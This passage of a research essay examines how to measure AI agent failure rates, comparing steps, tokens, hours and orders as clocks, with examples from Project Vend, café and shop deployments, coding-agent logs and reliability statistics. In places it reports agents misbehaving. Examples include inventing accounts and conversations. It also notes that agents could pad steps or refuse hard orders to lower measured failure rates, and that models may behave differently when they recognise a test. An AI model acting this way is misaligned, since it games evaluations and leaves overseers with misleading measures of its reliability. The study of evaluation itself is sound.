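Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a trial in spring 2025 in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent could find suppliers and take requests, but it sold metal cubes at a loss and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had invented. On 31 March it made up a conversation with a non-existent employee, and the next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer. It later returned to normal without anyone fixing it.

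The agent's instructions defined bankruptcy as a balance below zero, but Anthropic judged the agent by the whole range of its mistakes. We could measure the time to failure up to the first sale at a loss, the first invented fact or the first day of the identity episode. Whichever event we choose, the data come from a single run of one shop for one month.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a December follow-up, covers several more months and additional shops in New York and London. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic replaced the model twice, added tools and changed the instructions during this period, so the improvement doesn't show that an agent becomes more reliable with time. The risk from customers also changed. Staff had enjoyed talking the agent into discounts but grew tired of it after months. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* found new ways to get things for free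 when Anthropic gave them the system.

Neither account gives the number of steps or tokens, so the shop's losses per week can't be converted into a rate per step and compared with the rate for the simulated business in Vending-Bench, even though Andon Labs helped to run both.

Andon Labs started two longer deployments in April 2026. One is a café in Stockholm where an agent based on Google's Gemini manages human staff. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that after about four weeks the agent had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and taken $5,700 in sales. On some days it ordered bread too late, and the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also ordered supplies it didn't need, which an Andon Labs employee blamed on old orders dropping out of its context. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t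 turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café was still unprofitable after seven months. On many days the agent's tokens cost at least as much as the café took in. This is not enough to work out how many tokens it used, because the price of a token depends on its category.

The other deployment, a shop in San Francisco, was still in business in August, according to Barmann (2026) in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*. That month the agent dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that the agent had forgotten the policy it had written. The date of the dismissal is known, but the agent may have lost track of the policy long before anyone had a reason to notice.

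#### How long coding agents work unattended

The largest set of field data covers much shorter periods. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how long each turn of its coding agent, Claude Code, lasts before the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Newer models and usage patterns have probably changed these figures since.

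Anthropic calls the length of a turn an imperfect proxy for autonomy, partly because a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn. Turns also end for reasons other than failure. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, but experienced users also approved actions automatically more often and stepped in when they saw a need. In a sample of interruptions, users stepped in 32% of the time to supply missing context or corrections, and 17% of the time because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. When Claude stopped on its own, 12% of the time it was to ask for missing credentials or access. That problem appears in these data as a pause, but it could end an unattended run.

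To turn the interruptions into an hourly rate, we would need the total or average length of the turns. The median isn't enough, because a few very long turns can contribute a large share of the hours. Converting to steps would also require the number of tool calls per turn. Anthropic separately analysed 998,481 tool calls, but these came from customers' own agents, not the agents whose turns it timed, and it couldn't reliably link the calls into sessions.

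### What a 30-hour run proves

If an agent runs for 30 hours without failing and its hazard is constant, the 95% upper limit on the hazard is about 3/30, or 0.1 per hour. The run is therefore consistent with an agent that fails every ten hours on average. The evidence is weaker if the developer made several attempts and reported the longest, because an agent with that failure rate has a 5% chance of lasting 30 hours in one attempt but a 64% chance of doing so at least once in 20.

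The amount of work matters just as much. Thirty hours might contain 3,000 steps or 60, so the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.001 or 0.05 per step. In the second phase of Project Vend, the shopkeeper and a second agent acting as its chief executive sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence". In one message, an agent celebrated a duration of 12 hours 47 minutes. The agents used steps and tokens during those hours but did little for the shop, so even a step count would have overstated how much they were tested. A list of completed orders would have been more informative. Seven months running a café is also a milder test than it sounds, because most days brought fewer than ten purchases.

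The scaffold can also keep a run going after the agent has failed or tried to stop. The software behind *EdgeBench* discourages agents from finishing early and resumes runs after crashes and brief provider errors, so a 12-hour run may include several interruptions. This does little harm in that test, because the software also tracks the agent's progress by scoring its work at fixed intervals.

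## Testing which clock makes agents comparable

Steps, tokens, simulated days and wall-clock hours are each a good time scale for some kinds of failure and a misleading one for others. If a log records several of them for the same runs, we can test which one allows a fair comparison between agents. Reliability statisticians have worked on this problem since at least the 1970s, because many machines age in more than one way, as a car does in years and miles.

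### Cars, aircraft and blast furnaces

In *A Note on Multiple Time Scales in Life Testing*, Farewell and Cox (1979) looked for a single time scale that would explain a pattern of failures simply. In their example, a woman's risk of breast cancer may depend on both her age and the time since the birth of her first child, and they combined the two into one scale. They wanted a scale that "accounts for as much of the variation as possible", but Duchesne points out that they never defined exactly what would make a scale good.

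In *Choice of the best time scale for system reliability analysis* (1993), Kordonsky and Gertsbakh compare operating time, the number of heavy load cycles, the number of light ones, and weighted sums of these. They define the best scale as the one on which the standard deviation of the machines' lifetimes, divided by their average, is smallest. In *System state monitoring and lifetime scales—I* (1995), they use a weighted sum to monitor critical systems. If all aircraft of one type tend to fail near the same reading on that scale, their operator needs only one maintenance schedule.

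*Alternative scales in reliability models for a repairable system* (Syamsundar, Naikan and Wu, 2020) reports that Duchesne and Lawless also want a scale to make scientific sense. For example, steelmakers judge a blast furnace by the tonnes of iron it has produced and schedule major repairs accordingly. The paper also cites work on cars that ties random failures to calendar time and wear to mileage. A Leiden dissertation, *Statistical analysis of time-to-event data with multiple time scales* (2026), explains such differences by treating each time scale as a proxy for a mechanism that causes the event. Two kinds of failure in the same agent may therefore need different clocks.

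Duchesne calls a clock ideal if

P(T > t | usage history) = G(φ(t)),

where T is the real time of failure, φ(t) is the clock's reading at time t, and G is a single survival curve that applies to every unit. This is the comparability requirement as a formula, since two units with the same reading have the same chance of having survived. An ideal clock always exists, because a unit's own cumulative hazard has this property. That is little help in practice, since we would have to know the hazard already. The useful question is whether a simple counter, or a simple combination of counters, comes close.

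### Collapsibility

The most useful simplifying condition dates from 1995. Oakes (2026), in *On Multiple Time Scales and Collapsibility*, reviews the condition, which Oakes introduced. Suppose we record real time t and a second counter y(t), such as the number of steps taken so far. Failure is collapsible in these two counters if

P(T > t | whole history of y up to t) = S(t, y(t)).

Failure is collapsible if a run's chance of having survived depends only on its current clock readings, not on the path it took to reach them. Suppose two runs have each taken 200 steps in five hours. The first took all its steps in the first hour and then waited, while the second took 40 an hour. If failure is collapsible, both are equally likely to have survived. If a burst of steps can make a provider block the agent, the first run is at greater risk, so failure is not collapsible.

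Collapsibility lets us combine the two readings into one clock. The simplest case is an additive hazard, in which elapsed time and use each contribute their own risk. Singpurwalla and Wilson (1998), in *Failure models indexed by two scales*, link time and usage through an additive hazard and apply their model to warranties. Suppose time adds a constant risk a per hour and each step adds a constant risk b. Then

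h(t) = a + b × (dy/dt), and so H(t) = a·t + b·y(t).

The cumulative hazard depends only on the two totals, so failure is collapsible and the weighted sum is an ideal clock.

This solves the problem of the invented agent that failed through bad decisions at 0.001 per step and expired logins at 0.05 per hour. Its cumulative hazard is 0.001 × (steps + 50 × hours). If we count each hour as 50 extra steps, its failure rate is 0.001 per combined unit, however fast it runs. Oakes describes such a weight as an exchange rate between measures of time. In an example model from Duchesne, each pack of cigarettes ages a smoker by one day, so a 50-year-old who has smoked 3,650 packs is as old as a non-smoker of 60.

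*On the Collapsibility of Lifetime Regression Models* (Duchesne and Rosenthal, 2003) points out that the damage from time and use has to be cumulative and permanent. This is doubtful for agents, because a scaffold that restores an earlier clean state can undo some damage. The timing of the restore may therefore matter as well as the final step count.

Duchesne and Rosenthal also wrote that a general test of collapsibility was still an open problem. Ordinary logs may not help much with such a test. If every run keeps a steady pace, no two runs can reach the same total steps and hours by different paths. Testers could create different paths by making half the runs start fast and finish slowly, and the other half do the reverse, with the same total steps and hours. Different survival rates at the end would show that the order of the fast and slow periods matters.

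### From agent logs to failure rates

To compare clocks on agents, an analyst first has to define failure without using any of the candidate clocks. *Aegis* (2025), a study of how agents fail in their environments, stopped each task after 20 turns or 20,000 tokens. Reaching one of these limits caused 45% of failures on retail tasks and 83% on customer-management tasks, where the token limit was the main problem. If reaching a limit counts as failure, most of the customer-management failures occur at almost exactly 20,000 tokens. Their relative spread in tokens would be very small, and Kordonsky and Gertsbakh's rule would favor the token clock only because the testers had set a token limit.

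The log should record every counter at every step: model calls, tool calls, tokens written, new tokens read, old tokens resent, simulated time and real time, with waiting time recorded separately. It should also show when observation began. If a log starts at step 300, after a handover from another system, the analyst must not count the earlier steps as failure-free steps for the agent, because any run that failed before step 300 would be missing from the log.

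Counting time before observation began can make two clocks appear to disagree. In *Time Scales in Epidemiological Analysis*, Chalise, Chicken and McGee (2015) estimated the effect of blood pressure on death from coronary heart disease, using data on 54 groups of people with 14,156 such deaths. They used two clocks, the time since a person joined the study and the person's age. The estimates differed significantly in 40 groups, and in five of those the analysis by age implied that high blood pressure was protective. But that analysis treated people as if researchers had observed them since birth. When Chalise and colleagues counted each person as at risk only from the age of joining, the two clocks agreed in 51 of the 54 groups.

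The agents also need to attempt the same tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a program that predicts, from the task alone, whether an agent will fix a software bug. Given one success and one failure, it ranks the success higher about 84% of the time, which is within the range for systems that watch the agent work. An agent that gets harder tasks will therefore look worse on every clock.

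With these precautions, each run contributes exposure on every clock until it first fails or observation ends. The simplest summary is the average hazard for each group of runs on each clock. A regression like the one Bogdanov and colleagues used on the marshmallow game is more flexible. To test a token clock the same way, an analyst would create one row of data per fixed number of tokens, for example 100,000, instead of one per step, and include an indicator for each group. If a clock makes the groups comparable, the coefficients on the group indicators should be close to zero.

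The comparison is worth repeating separately for the early and late parts of the runs, because two groups can have the same average rate if one fails mostly at the start and the other mostly at the end.

Duchesne also proves that, on an ideal clock, the readings at failure are statistically independent of how each unit was used. So within a group, fast and slow runs should fail at similar readings. To test this, the analyst should measure pace over an early stretch that every run in the comparison survived, such as the first 20 steps. Tokens per step rise during a run because the growing history is re-sent at each step, so if pace were measured over whole runs, those that failed early would seem to have a low token pace on any clock.

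### One model in two scaffolds

Suppose the same model attempts the same tasks in two scaffolds, X and Y, and the tester records the following.

| Invented example | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 20 | 22 |
| Steps | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Tokens processed | 50 million | 600 million |
| Failures per 1,000 steps | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Failures per million tokens | 0.40 | 0.037 |

The failure rates differ by 10% when measured per step and 11-fold when measured per token. Desai and colleagues found that GPT-5.5's token use differed by a similar factor between two scaffolds, so the example is plausible.

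Each scaffold took 10,000 steps, so if their true failure rates per step were equal, each of the 42 failures would be equally likely to come from either one. A split at least as uneven as 20 to 22 would then happen 88% of the time. If the rates per token were equal, scaffold X would account for only one in 13 failures, or about three of the 42, and the chance of it having 20 or more would be below one in a billion. We can therefore reject the token clock and keep the step clock.

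Keeping the step clock doesn't prove that the rates per step are equal. With so few failures, the 95% interval for Y's rate per step runs from 0.6 to 2.0 times X's rate. To show that two equal rates differ by no more than about 20%, a tester would need roughly 230 failures in each scaffold. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, but failures in repeated runs of one task often aren't, as in the METR data that Zhao analysed. If the 42 failures came from only ten tasks, they would contain much less information than 42 independent failures. To account for this, a tester can recalculate the comparison many times on random samples of whole tasks, instead of treating every run as separate evidence.

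#### Fitting a combined clock

If neither steps nor tokens alone make the agents comparable, the analyst can try a weighted sum of the two. Here, counting each million tokens as 1.8 extra steps makes the two rates exactly equal. One adjustable weight can usually remove the difference between two groups, so this match doesn't show that the sum is the right clock. The analyst should test the weight on a third scaffold whose data they didn't use to choose it.

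The weight is also very uncertain. The same 95% interval allows any value from zero to about 20 steps per million tokens. If the weight is zero, tokens add no risk of their own, but if it is 20, they account for more than half of the risk in scaffold Y.

Duchesne also considers a multiplicative clock, which in this case is

steps^(1−η) × tokens^η.

The weight η is 0 for a pure step clock and 1 for a pure token clock. When the hazard on the combined clock is constant and every run has a steady pace, the variance of the estimated weight is approximately

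1 / (n × Var(ln θ)),

where n is the number of failures and θ is the number of tokens per step. In our example, θ is 5,000 in X and 60,000 in Y, and the estimate of η is 0.04 with a standard error of 0.12. That is precise enough to rule out a pure token clock. If Y used only 20% more tokens per step than X, the standard error would be about 1.7, which is useless for a number between 0 and 1. It would take about 7,800 failures instead of 42 to restore the precision. Choosing scaffolds with very different token use is therefore much more efficient than running more tests on similar ones.

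In one of Duchesne's simulations, with 100 failures and usage patterns based on car warranty data, the true weight on usage in a weighted sum was 840 and the estimate was 30 million. The predicted chances of survival were still close to the true ones, because usage already dominated the sum and increasing its weight further made almost no difference. A combined clock can predict well for agents like those in the data even when its weights are badly wrong, but we shouldn't trust it for a scaffold with a very different pace.

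When there are many failures, analysts don't have to choose a single clock. Carollo, Putter and colleagues (2025), in *Competing risks models with two time scales*, estimate a hazard that varies smoothly over two clocks at once, with a separate surface for each cause of failure. The method is intended for medical uses, such as studying deaths after a cancer diagnosis, which depend on both age and time since the diagnosis. An agent could have one surface for bad decisions and another for expired logins, each over steps and hours, but forty-two failures would be far too few to estimate them.

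### Is a smaller spread better?

Kordonsky and Gertsbakh's rule also favors steps in the invented case. If the hazard is constant on a clock, the standard deviation of the failure times equals their average, so the relative spread is 1 whether the agent is safe or dangerous. Assuming each scaffold has a constant hazard and uses a constant number of tokens per step, the combined failure times from both scaffolds have a relative spread of about 1.0 in steps and 1.5 in tokens. The spread is larger in tokens because the two scaffolds have very different average failure times on that clock.

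But an analyst can reduce the spread without explaining anything about the failures. Suppose failures occur at a constant hazard of 0.01 per step. Replacing each step count with its square root lowers the relative spread from 1 to 0.52, and using the logarithm instead lowers it to about 0.3, though the runs still fail in the same order. Counting in tenths of a step before taking the logarithm would shrink the spread further.

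Duchesne explains that any increasing function of an ideal clock is also ideal, but its relative spread can be different. We therefore can't use the rule to choose between steps and the logarithm of steps. The rule works within a restricted set of clocks. For weighted sums, Duchesne proves that it identifies the ideal clock if the set contains one and each unit has a steady pace.

Total tokens cause the opposite problem, because they grow roughly with the square of the number of steps when a scaffold resends its full history. An agent with a constant hazard per step would then have a relative spread of about 2.2 in total tokens, against 1 in steps. The spread is lower in steps only because total tokens grow faster. Steps contain no extra information about when the agent fails, since each count can be calculated from the other within that scaffold.

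Relative spread is also hard to calculate when most runs end without a failure, as they did in the marshmallow game. Kordonsky and Gertsbakh's solution assumes a particular mathematical form for the survival curve. Duchesne objects that the method was supposed to avoid this assumption.

A test based on the order of failures, such as the log-rank test, is safer for most agent data. It handles censored runs, and its result doesn't change if the analyst takes the square root or logarithm of every clock reading. It directly tests whether runs in one scaffold tend to fail at earlier readings than runs in the other.

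### Differences the clock should keep

Equal rates are a sensible goal when we expect the groups to be equally reliable, but a poor one when we want to find out whether one model is better than another. Suppose a second model fails twice as often as the first in both scaffolds, while using the same number of steps and tokens.

| Invented example | Failures | Per 1,000 steps | Per million tokens |
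|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 in X | 20 | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Model 1 in Y | 22 | 2.2 | 0.037 |
| Model 2 in X | 40 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| Model 2 in Y | 44 | 4.4 | 0.073 |

Within either scaffold, model 2 has twice the failure rate of model 1 on both clocks. Across scaffolds, the token clock is misleading because model 2 in Y fails less than a fifth as often per token as model 1 in X, although it fails more than twice as often per step.

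Now suppose model 2 also writes twice as much text at each step. The two models would have the same failure rate per token written. An analyst who looked for the clock with the smallest differences between models would choose tokens written and conclude that the models are equally reliable. But over the same number of steps on the same tasks, model 2 would still produce twice as many failures, and its extra text would not reduce the harm to users.

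The analyst should therefore choose the clock by comparing scaffolds for a fixed model, and only afterwards use it to compare models. A regression can estimate both differences together:

ln(expected failures) = ln(exposure) + model effect + scaffold effect.

The best clock for comparing models keeps the scaffold effect close to zero and lets the model effect be any size. In the example, the scaffold effect on the step clock is 10% and the model effect is a factor of two. If model 2 failed twice as often as model 1 in scaffold X but equally often in Y, the equation would need another term for the combination of model and scaffold, and no single figure would describe the difference between the models.

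Scaffolds can also change how well an agent works, for example by giving it a poor summary of its history. Forcing the scaffold effect to zero would then hide a real fault. One way to isolate the effect of accounting is to count the same completed runs under different rules, such as counting two tool calls as one step or leaving out cached tokens. The agent's behavior is the same under each rule, so any difference in the rate must come from the accounting. A difference between scaffolds that remains when both are counted under the same rules could reflect a real difference in reliability and deserves investigation.

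### Exposure that the agent controls

An agent in trouble often takes more steps, which violates the statistical theory's assumption that usage is independent of failure. This can have a large effect on failure rates.

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) measured run lengths in several coding scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified, failed runs were 82.5% longer than successful ones in OpenHands and 18.5% longer in SWE-agent. The published differences imply about 53 steps for a success and 97 for a failure in OpenHands, and about 119 and 141 in SWE-agent. If each scaffold failed on half of its tasks, OpenHands would have 6.6 failures per 1,000 steps and SWE-agent 3.8, so SWE-agent would look much safer per step even though both completed the same share of tasks. The study suggests that SWE-agent's many small steps make each wrong one less serious. That may be true, but SWE-agent would have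 the lower rate per step even without that benefit.

Tokens have the same problem. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) gives coding agents a series of requests in rounds. Failing runs wrote 1.1 to 3.1 times as many tokens as passing runs at the same round. The study warns that code in a difficult state could cause both the failure and the extra effort. Dividing failures by tokens would then partly hide the difficulty, because the failures of struggling runs would be divided by more tokens.

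High step counts can have different causes. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* reports that one model averaged 62 turns on a set of software tasks, and attributes this to retries after failures. *T1* lists three possible reasons for growth in turns: useful extra work, repetition that the training reward encourages, and loss of memory. It warns against penalising long runs before finding out which applies, since a penalty wouldn't fix a faulty memory.

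Several precautions reduce the problem:

- Stop counting exposure at the first failure. In the run with the renamed "Alex Turner" account, the 81 turns of waiting then don't count.
- Define idle steps in advance, before looking at which runs failed, and report the rate with and without them.
- Identify loops and report how much of the exposure they contribute.
- Show the average number of steps per task beside the failure rate per step.

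Desai and colleagues found that repeated calls made up 32% of calls in Terminus 2 and 4% in Claude Code. If the same shares applied before a failure, removing the repeats would raise the failure rate per call by 47% and 4% respectively. But removing every repeat would sometimes discard useful work, such as rerunning a test after editing a file. A repeated call that returns the same result is a better candidate for removal.

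Stopping at the first failure doesn't correct for padding before it. If an agent adds 10,000 harmless status checks to 10,000 useful steps, its failure rate per step falls by half. A developer who rewards low failure rates per step could unintentionally train an agent to add such checks.

### Orders, decisions and other units of work

One alternative is to divide failures by the work the agent has to accomplish, as steelmakers count tonnes of iron. That could be orders handled, support requests closed or invoices paid. Customers decide how many orders arrive, so the agent can't lower its failure rate by adding trivial steps such as checking a progress bar. These units also match what the owner wants to buy.

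Counting failures per order instead of per step can change the comparison even when the step clock works well. Suppose scaffold X needs 20 steps per order and scaffold Y needs 10. In 10,000 steps, X handles 500 orders and Y handles 1,000. Their failure rates per step are nearly equal, but X fails on 4.0% of orders and Y on 2.2%, because each order takes half as many risky steps in Y. The step clock correctly shows that the steps are about equally risky, but the shop's owner should still prefer Y.

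But orders vary in difficulty. A refund dispute offers more chances to fail than the sale of a canned drink, and an agent that can refuse orders may lower its failure rate by refusing the hard ones. Testers can address this by giving every agent the same orders, counting refusals separately and reporting failure rates for each type of order. Some failures don't belong to any particular order, such as running out of money after paying too much rent or leaving a customer database open to the public.

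For misconduct or costly mistakes, decisions may be a better unit. Lies to suppliers can be divided by negotiations, and wrongful deletions by deletions. The marshmallow game fixed the number of decisions, but in ordinary work the agent often chooses how many to make, and a rate per decision can then hide recklessness. Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 requests. The first makes 1,000 deletions, of which 1% are wrong, and the second makes 100, of which 2% are wrong. The first is more accurate per deletion, but it wrongly deletes ten files while the second deletes two. Both factors belong in the result:

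failures per request = deletions per request × failures per deletion.

Wang and colleagues suggest a broader unit by counting the changes an agent makes outside itself. This count is harder to inflate than a count of steps, and such changes are often what causes harm. It still needs a definition of one change, since deleting a folder of 1,000 files could count as one change or 1,000. It also misses failures to act, such as when an agent should have cancelled a delivery but did nothing.

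### The nearest published comparisons

No published study appears to have tested which clock makes failure rates comparable, using one set of agent failures. Some studies report several counters for the same runs. For example, *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (2026) gives the average steps, time and tokens for each agent design, along with the expected time and tokens a user needs to get one success. These figures help with budgeting, but they don't show when runs fail. Vending-Bench ranks some models differently on two clocks but doesn't test which ranking is fairer.

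The closest experiment is Mittal's, which compared the same operations across different contexts and numbers of turns. A decline with a constant risk per operation fitted best in 28 of 36 model-task combinations. This gives some support to counting operations, though the earlier doubts about the old models and shortened contexts still apply.

Mittal also reports that average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, and concludes that the hazard rises during a run. The drop doesn't establish this, because accuracy would fall even if the risk of a first error stayed constant. Mittal found that agents rarely recover from an error, so a growing share of runs contain an earlier mistake that makes later steps wrong. To measure the hazard, we would have to count only first errors, among runs that had made none so far.

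SWE-Marathon already has much of what a proper test requires, including repeated attempts by some of the same models in different scaffolds. However, its published pass rates do not show when each failed run first went wrong. If annotators could mark that point using a written rule, without seeing the step or token counts, analysts could compare the clocks on the existing runs.

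## Forecasting weeks of real operation

To forecast whether an agent will get through the next two weeks, a shop owner needs more than a well-chosen failure rate per step. The owner needs to estimate both the risk per unit of use and the amount of use per real day. Engineers have split forecasts for ordinary software this way since the 1970s.

### Execution time and calendar time

Until 1975, models of software reliability used calendar time. As Lyu (2002) recounts in *Software Reliability Theory*, researchers found that the best curve differed from project to project. Calendar time did not directly account for how heavily people used each program.

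Musa (1975), in *A theory of software reliability and its application*, measured failures in execution time, which is the time a processor spends running the program. Musa first estimated how much execution time a program needed to reach a reliability goal, then converted the answer to calendar time. Musa (1979), in *Validity of Execution-Time Theory of Software Reliability*, compared most of the method's assumptions with data from real projects. Lyu reports substantial evidence that execution time works better than calendar time for modelling how software improves during testing.

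*Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) has an example that shows why converting processor time to calendar time needs its own model. Testers had seen 98 failures in 11 hours of processor time, spread over 73 days. The model estimated that the program needed another 4.9 processor hours to reach its target. At the average pace so far, this would have taken 33 days. The calendar model, which accounts for the available computers and testers, gave 3.3 days. The faster pace is plausible because the team could expect only about five more failures to investigate.

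The same split suits agents, because the risk per step depends mainly on the model, the scaffold and the kind of work, while the number of steps per day depends largely on the customers. If a shop gets busier, only the estimate of steps per day has to change. The owner can often work that out from business records, for example by multiplying 40 orders a day by five steps per order.

Musa and Ackerman also use an operational profile, a list of the kinds of input a program receives and how often each occurs. Testers who choose cases in these proportions measure the failure rate that users will experience. Testers in a hurry skip repetitive cases, which raises the measured rate. In the example above, the rate doubled, so Musa and Ackerman halved it to predict the rate in use.

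Agent tests often include a larger share of difficult work than real operation does. Suppose 90% of an agent's real steps are routine, with a failure risk of 0.0001 each, and 10% are difficult, with a risk of 0.0011 each. The average risk is 0.0002 per step, but a test with equal numbers of both would measure 0.0006. Weighting each kind of step by its real frequency corrects this. Dividing by three would also work for this agent, but an agent that handles difficult steps better would need a different divisor.

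An agent can fail while it does nothing, for example by missing a deadline, so Musa and Ackerman's premise that software "that is never executed never fails" doesn't hold for agents. A forecast for an agent therefore needs a term for days as well as one for steps.

### A 14-day forecast

Let D be the number of real days, n the number of steps per day, λ the risk per step and μ the external risk per day, from hazards such as outages. The cumulative hazard is

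H(D) = n × D × λ + D × μ,

and the chance of getting through D days without a failure is e^(−H(D)). This is the additive clock of steps and hours, with the steps written as a daily load.

A hypothetical agent has a failure risk of 0.0002 per step and a further risk of 0.01 per day from external causes. It takes 200 steps a day in a busy role and 20 in a quiet one. A compressed test runs the same number of steps at 400 an hour, so it covers two weeks of the busy role's work in seven hours.

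| Invented example | Busy role | Quiet role |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in 14 days | 2,800 | 280 |
| Cumulative hazard from steps | 0.56 | 0.056 |
| Cumulative hazard from days | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Survival over 14 real days | 50% | 82% |
| Survival in the compressed test | 57% | 95% |

The compressed test measures the risk per step correctly but includes almost none of the external risk. It predicts that 43% of runs will fail in the busy role, but 50% will. In the quiet role, it predicts 5%, but 18% will. The error is larger for the quiet role because the external risk, which accumulates with each day, makes up 71% of its cumulative hazard, compared with 20% in the busy role.

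The split also affects which improvements are worth making. Halving the risk per step raises survival from 50% to 66% in the busy role, but only from 82% to 85% in the quiet one. Halving the external risk instead, perhaps with longer-lasting logins and a backup provider, would raise survival in the quiet role to 88%.

If someone repairs the agent after each failure and lets it continue, the owner may care more about the number of failures than about survival. If the rates stay the same after a repair, the expected number is H(D), or 0.7 failures per busy agent in two weeks.

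### When the load varies

Now suppose the same agent works in many shops, half of which need 100 steps a day and half 300, so the average load is still 200. Over 14 days, 66% of the agents with the light load survive and 38% of those with the heavy load, or 52% overall.

Using the average load gives 50% survival because it ignores the shape of the survival curve, which flattens as the hazard adds up. Reducing the load from 200 steps a day to 100 raises survival by 16 percentage points, while increasing it to 300 lowers survival by only 12. The discrepancy grows over time, and after 60 days the average load gives 5% survival while the mixture gives 9%. As in the mix of fast and slow runs, the pooled hazard falls, from 0.050 to about 0.045 per day by day 14.

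Neither 50% nor 52% applies to any one owner, which matters more than the difference between them. An owner with a busy shop should plan for 38%.

Day-to-day variation within one shop matters much less. If every shop alternates between 100-step and 300-step days, each agent reaches 2,800 steps after 14 days, and survival is again 50%.

The future load is also uncertain. Syamsundar and colleagues note that nobody can know in advance how much use a machine will have had by its next failure, so they assume that the latest usage rate will continue. This is reasonable for a machine on a steady schedule, but less so for an agent whose owner gives it more work once it has proved useful. Forecasting failures under several possible loads would show how much the forecast depends on this assumption.

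### Accelerated life testing

Manufacturers often have to predict a long life from a short test. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of communications satellites, whose builders may have eight months to test parts that must last 10 to 15 years. For products that usually stand idle, the simplest way to shorten the test is to use them more often. Half of the bearings in one type of washing machine fail within 12 years at eight loads a week, but running 112 loads a week produces the same wear in about ten months.

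The calculation assumes that running a washing machine more often doesn't change how many loads its bearing can survive. Engineers call this reciprocity. It fails if a toaster has no time to cool between uses, because the extra heat adds a cause of failure. It also fails if a product deteriorates on standby, because a fast test leaves out most of that deterioration. It fails for some copier parts too, which last for more pages when the machine prints faster. A faster test is valid only if it preserves the causes of failure and their strength per unit of use.

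One way to check is to test at several use rates. Escobar and Meeker describe a common rule in which the test speeds up failure by a factor of

(use rate in the test / normal use rate)^p,

where engineers estimate p from tests at two or more rates. If reciprocity holds, p is 1.

This power rule can mislead when outside events cause some of the failures. Suppose a tester runs the invented agent at 9,600 steps a day, the pace of the seven-hour test, and then at 200. The hazards are 1.93 and 0.05 per day, which gives a p of 0.94. For the quiet role, at 20 steps a day, the rule then predicts a 92% chance of surviving two weeks, but the true figure is 82%, even though p is close to 1.

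The additive formula recovers both risks exactly from the same two measurements because the example assumes the formula is true. With a real agent, the tester would need a measurement at a third pace to check the formula.

### What a compressed test changes

Compression removes several sources of failure for an agent:

- The agent hardly waits, so it has little chance to miss a late reply or forget what it was waiting for.
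- Its surroundings stay the same. Prices, websites, staff and the model itself may all change in two weeks, but rarely in seven hours.
- It meets fewer interruptions, such as outages, restarts and people with new instructions.

Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos say that ignoring idle time is one of the main pitfalls of tests that increase the use rate. Simulations that keep their own calendar, such as Vending-Bench, can include delays and changing prices, but only those their designers thought of.

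In a real project described in *Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026), GPT-6.1 Sol managed two workers in Cairo over chat for five shifts, with a budget to build as many desk lamps as possible. On the last afternoon, the model's provider ran out of capacity, and the agent stopped responding before it had told the workers when to leave for the client's address. One of them eventually suggested leaving on their own. In Ahmed and Khalil's simulation of the project, the clock jumps ahead whenever the agent waits.

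Interruptions can also raise the risk at later steps. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) note in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study, that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. If so, a test without outages underestimates the risk per step and leaves out the external risk, so adding a term for days won't fully correct it.

Compression may add failures too. At 400 steps an hour, an agent may hit a provider's rate limits. An agent that would normally start each morning with a fresh context may carry one long history through the whole test. People also have less time to notice and correct a small mistake before it does harm.

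The agent may also behave differently because it recognises the test. Williams and colleagues had a model judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. An agent that suspects a test could become more or less careful, so we can't assume that a compressed test is always too optimistic.

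### Beyond the longest observed run

So far, the risk per step has stayed constant for all 2,800 steps. If the tests had stopped at step 500, their results could support a rate of 0.0002 up to that point but would provide no evidence about later steps. At 200 steps a day, those results would be compatible with all of the following.

| Risk per step after step 500 | Survival over 14 days |
|---|---|
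| Falls to 0.0001 | 63% |
| Stays at 0.0002 | 50% |
| Rises to 0.0004 | 31% |

More runs of 500 steps would make the early rate more precise but would not narrow this range. A hundred such runs provide 50,000 steps of exposure, all from the first 500 steps of a run. A fitted curve relies on an assumption where data are missing, which is why the Weibull and log-logistic curves disagreed so widely about METR's 99% horizons.

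The forecast reaches 5.6 times as far as the longest test in steps, and about 31 times as far in total tokens processed if the scaffold resends the full history. On a logarithmic scale, the gap looks small. Whichever time scale the forecaster uses, the same 2,300 steps are unobserved, and the forecast needs an assumption about the hazard during them.

Runs that survive a test can provide some evidence about how the agent will perform later. In the contamination model by Wang and colleagues, roughly half of the runs that survive 100 steps carry an uncorrected mistake if agents never recover from errors, but almost none do if recovery is common. Inspecting the files, notes and plans of surviving runs could help a tester distinguish these cases.

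Operators can also avoid some of the extrapolation by starting the agent each day with a fresh context. Two weeks then become 14 runs of 200 steps, each short enough for a 500-step test to cover. But a wrong entry in the agent's notes, an unpaid bill or a badly edited file can still cause harm on later days, so the test should start some runs from the notes and files of an agent that has already worked for weeks.

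### Forecasts checked against real use

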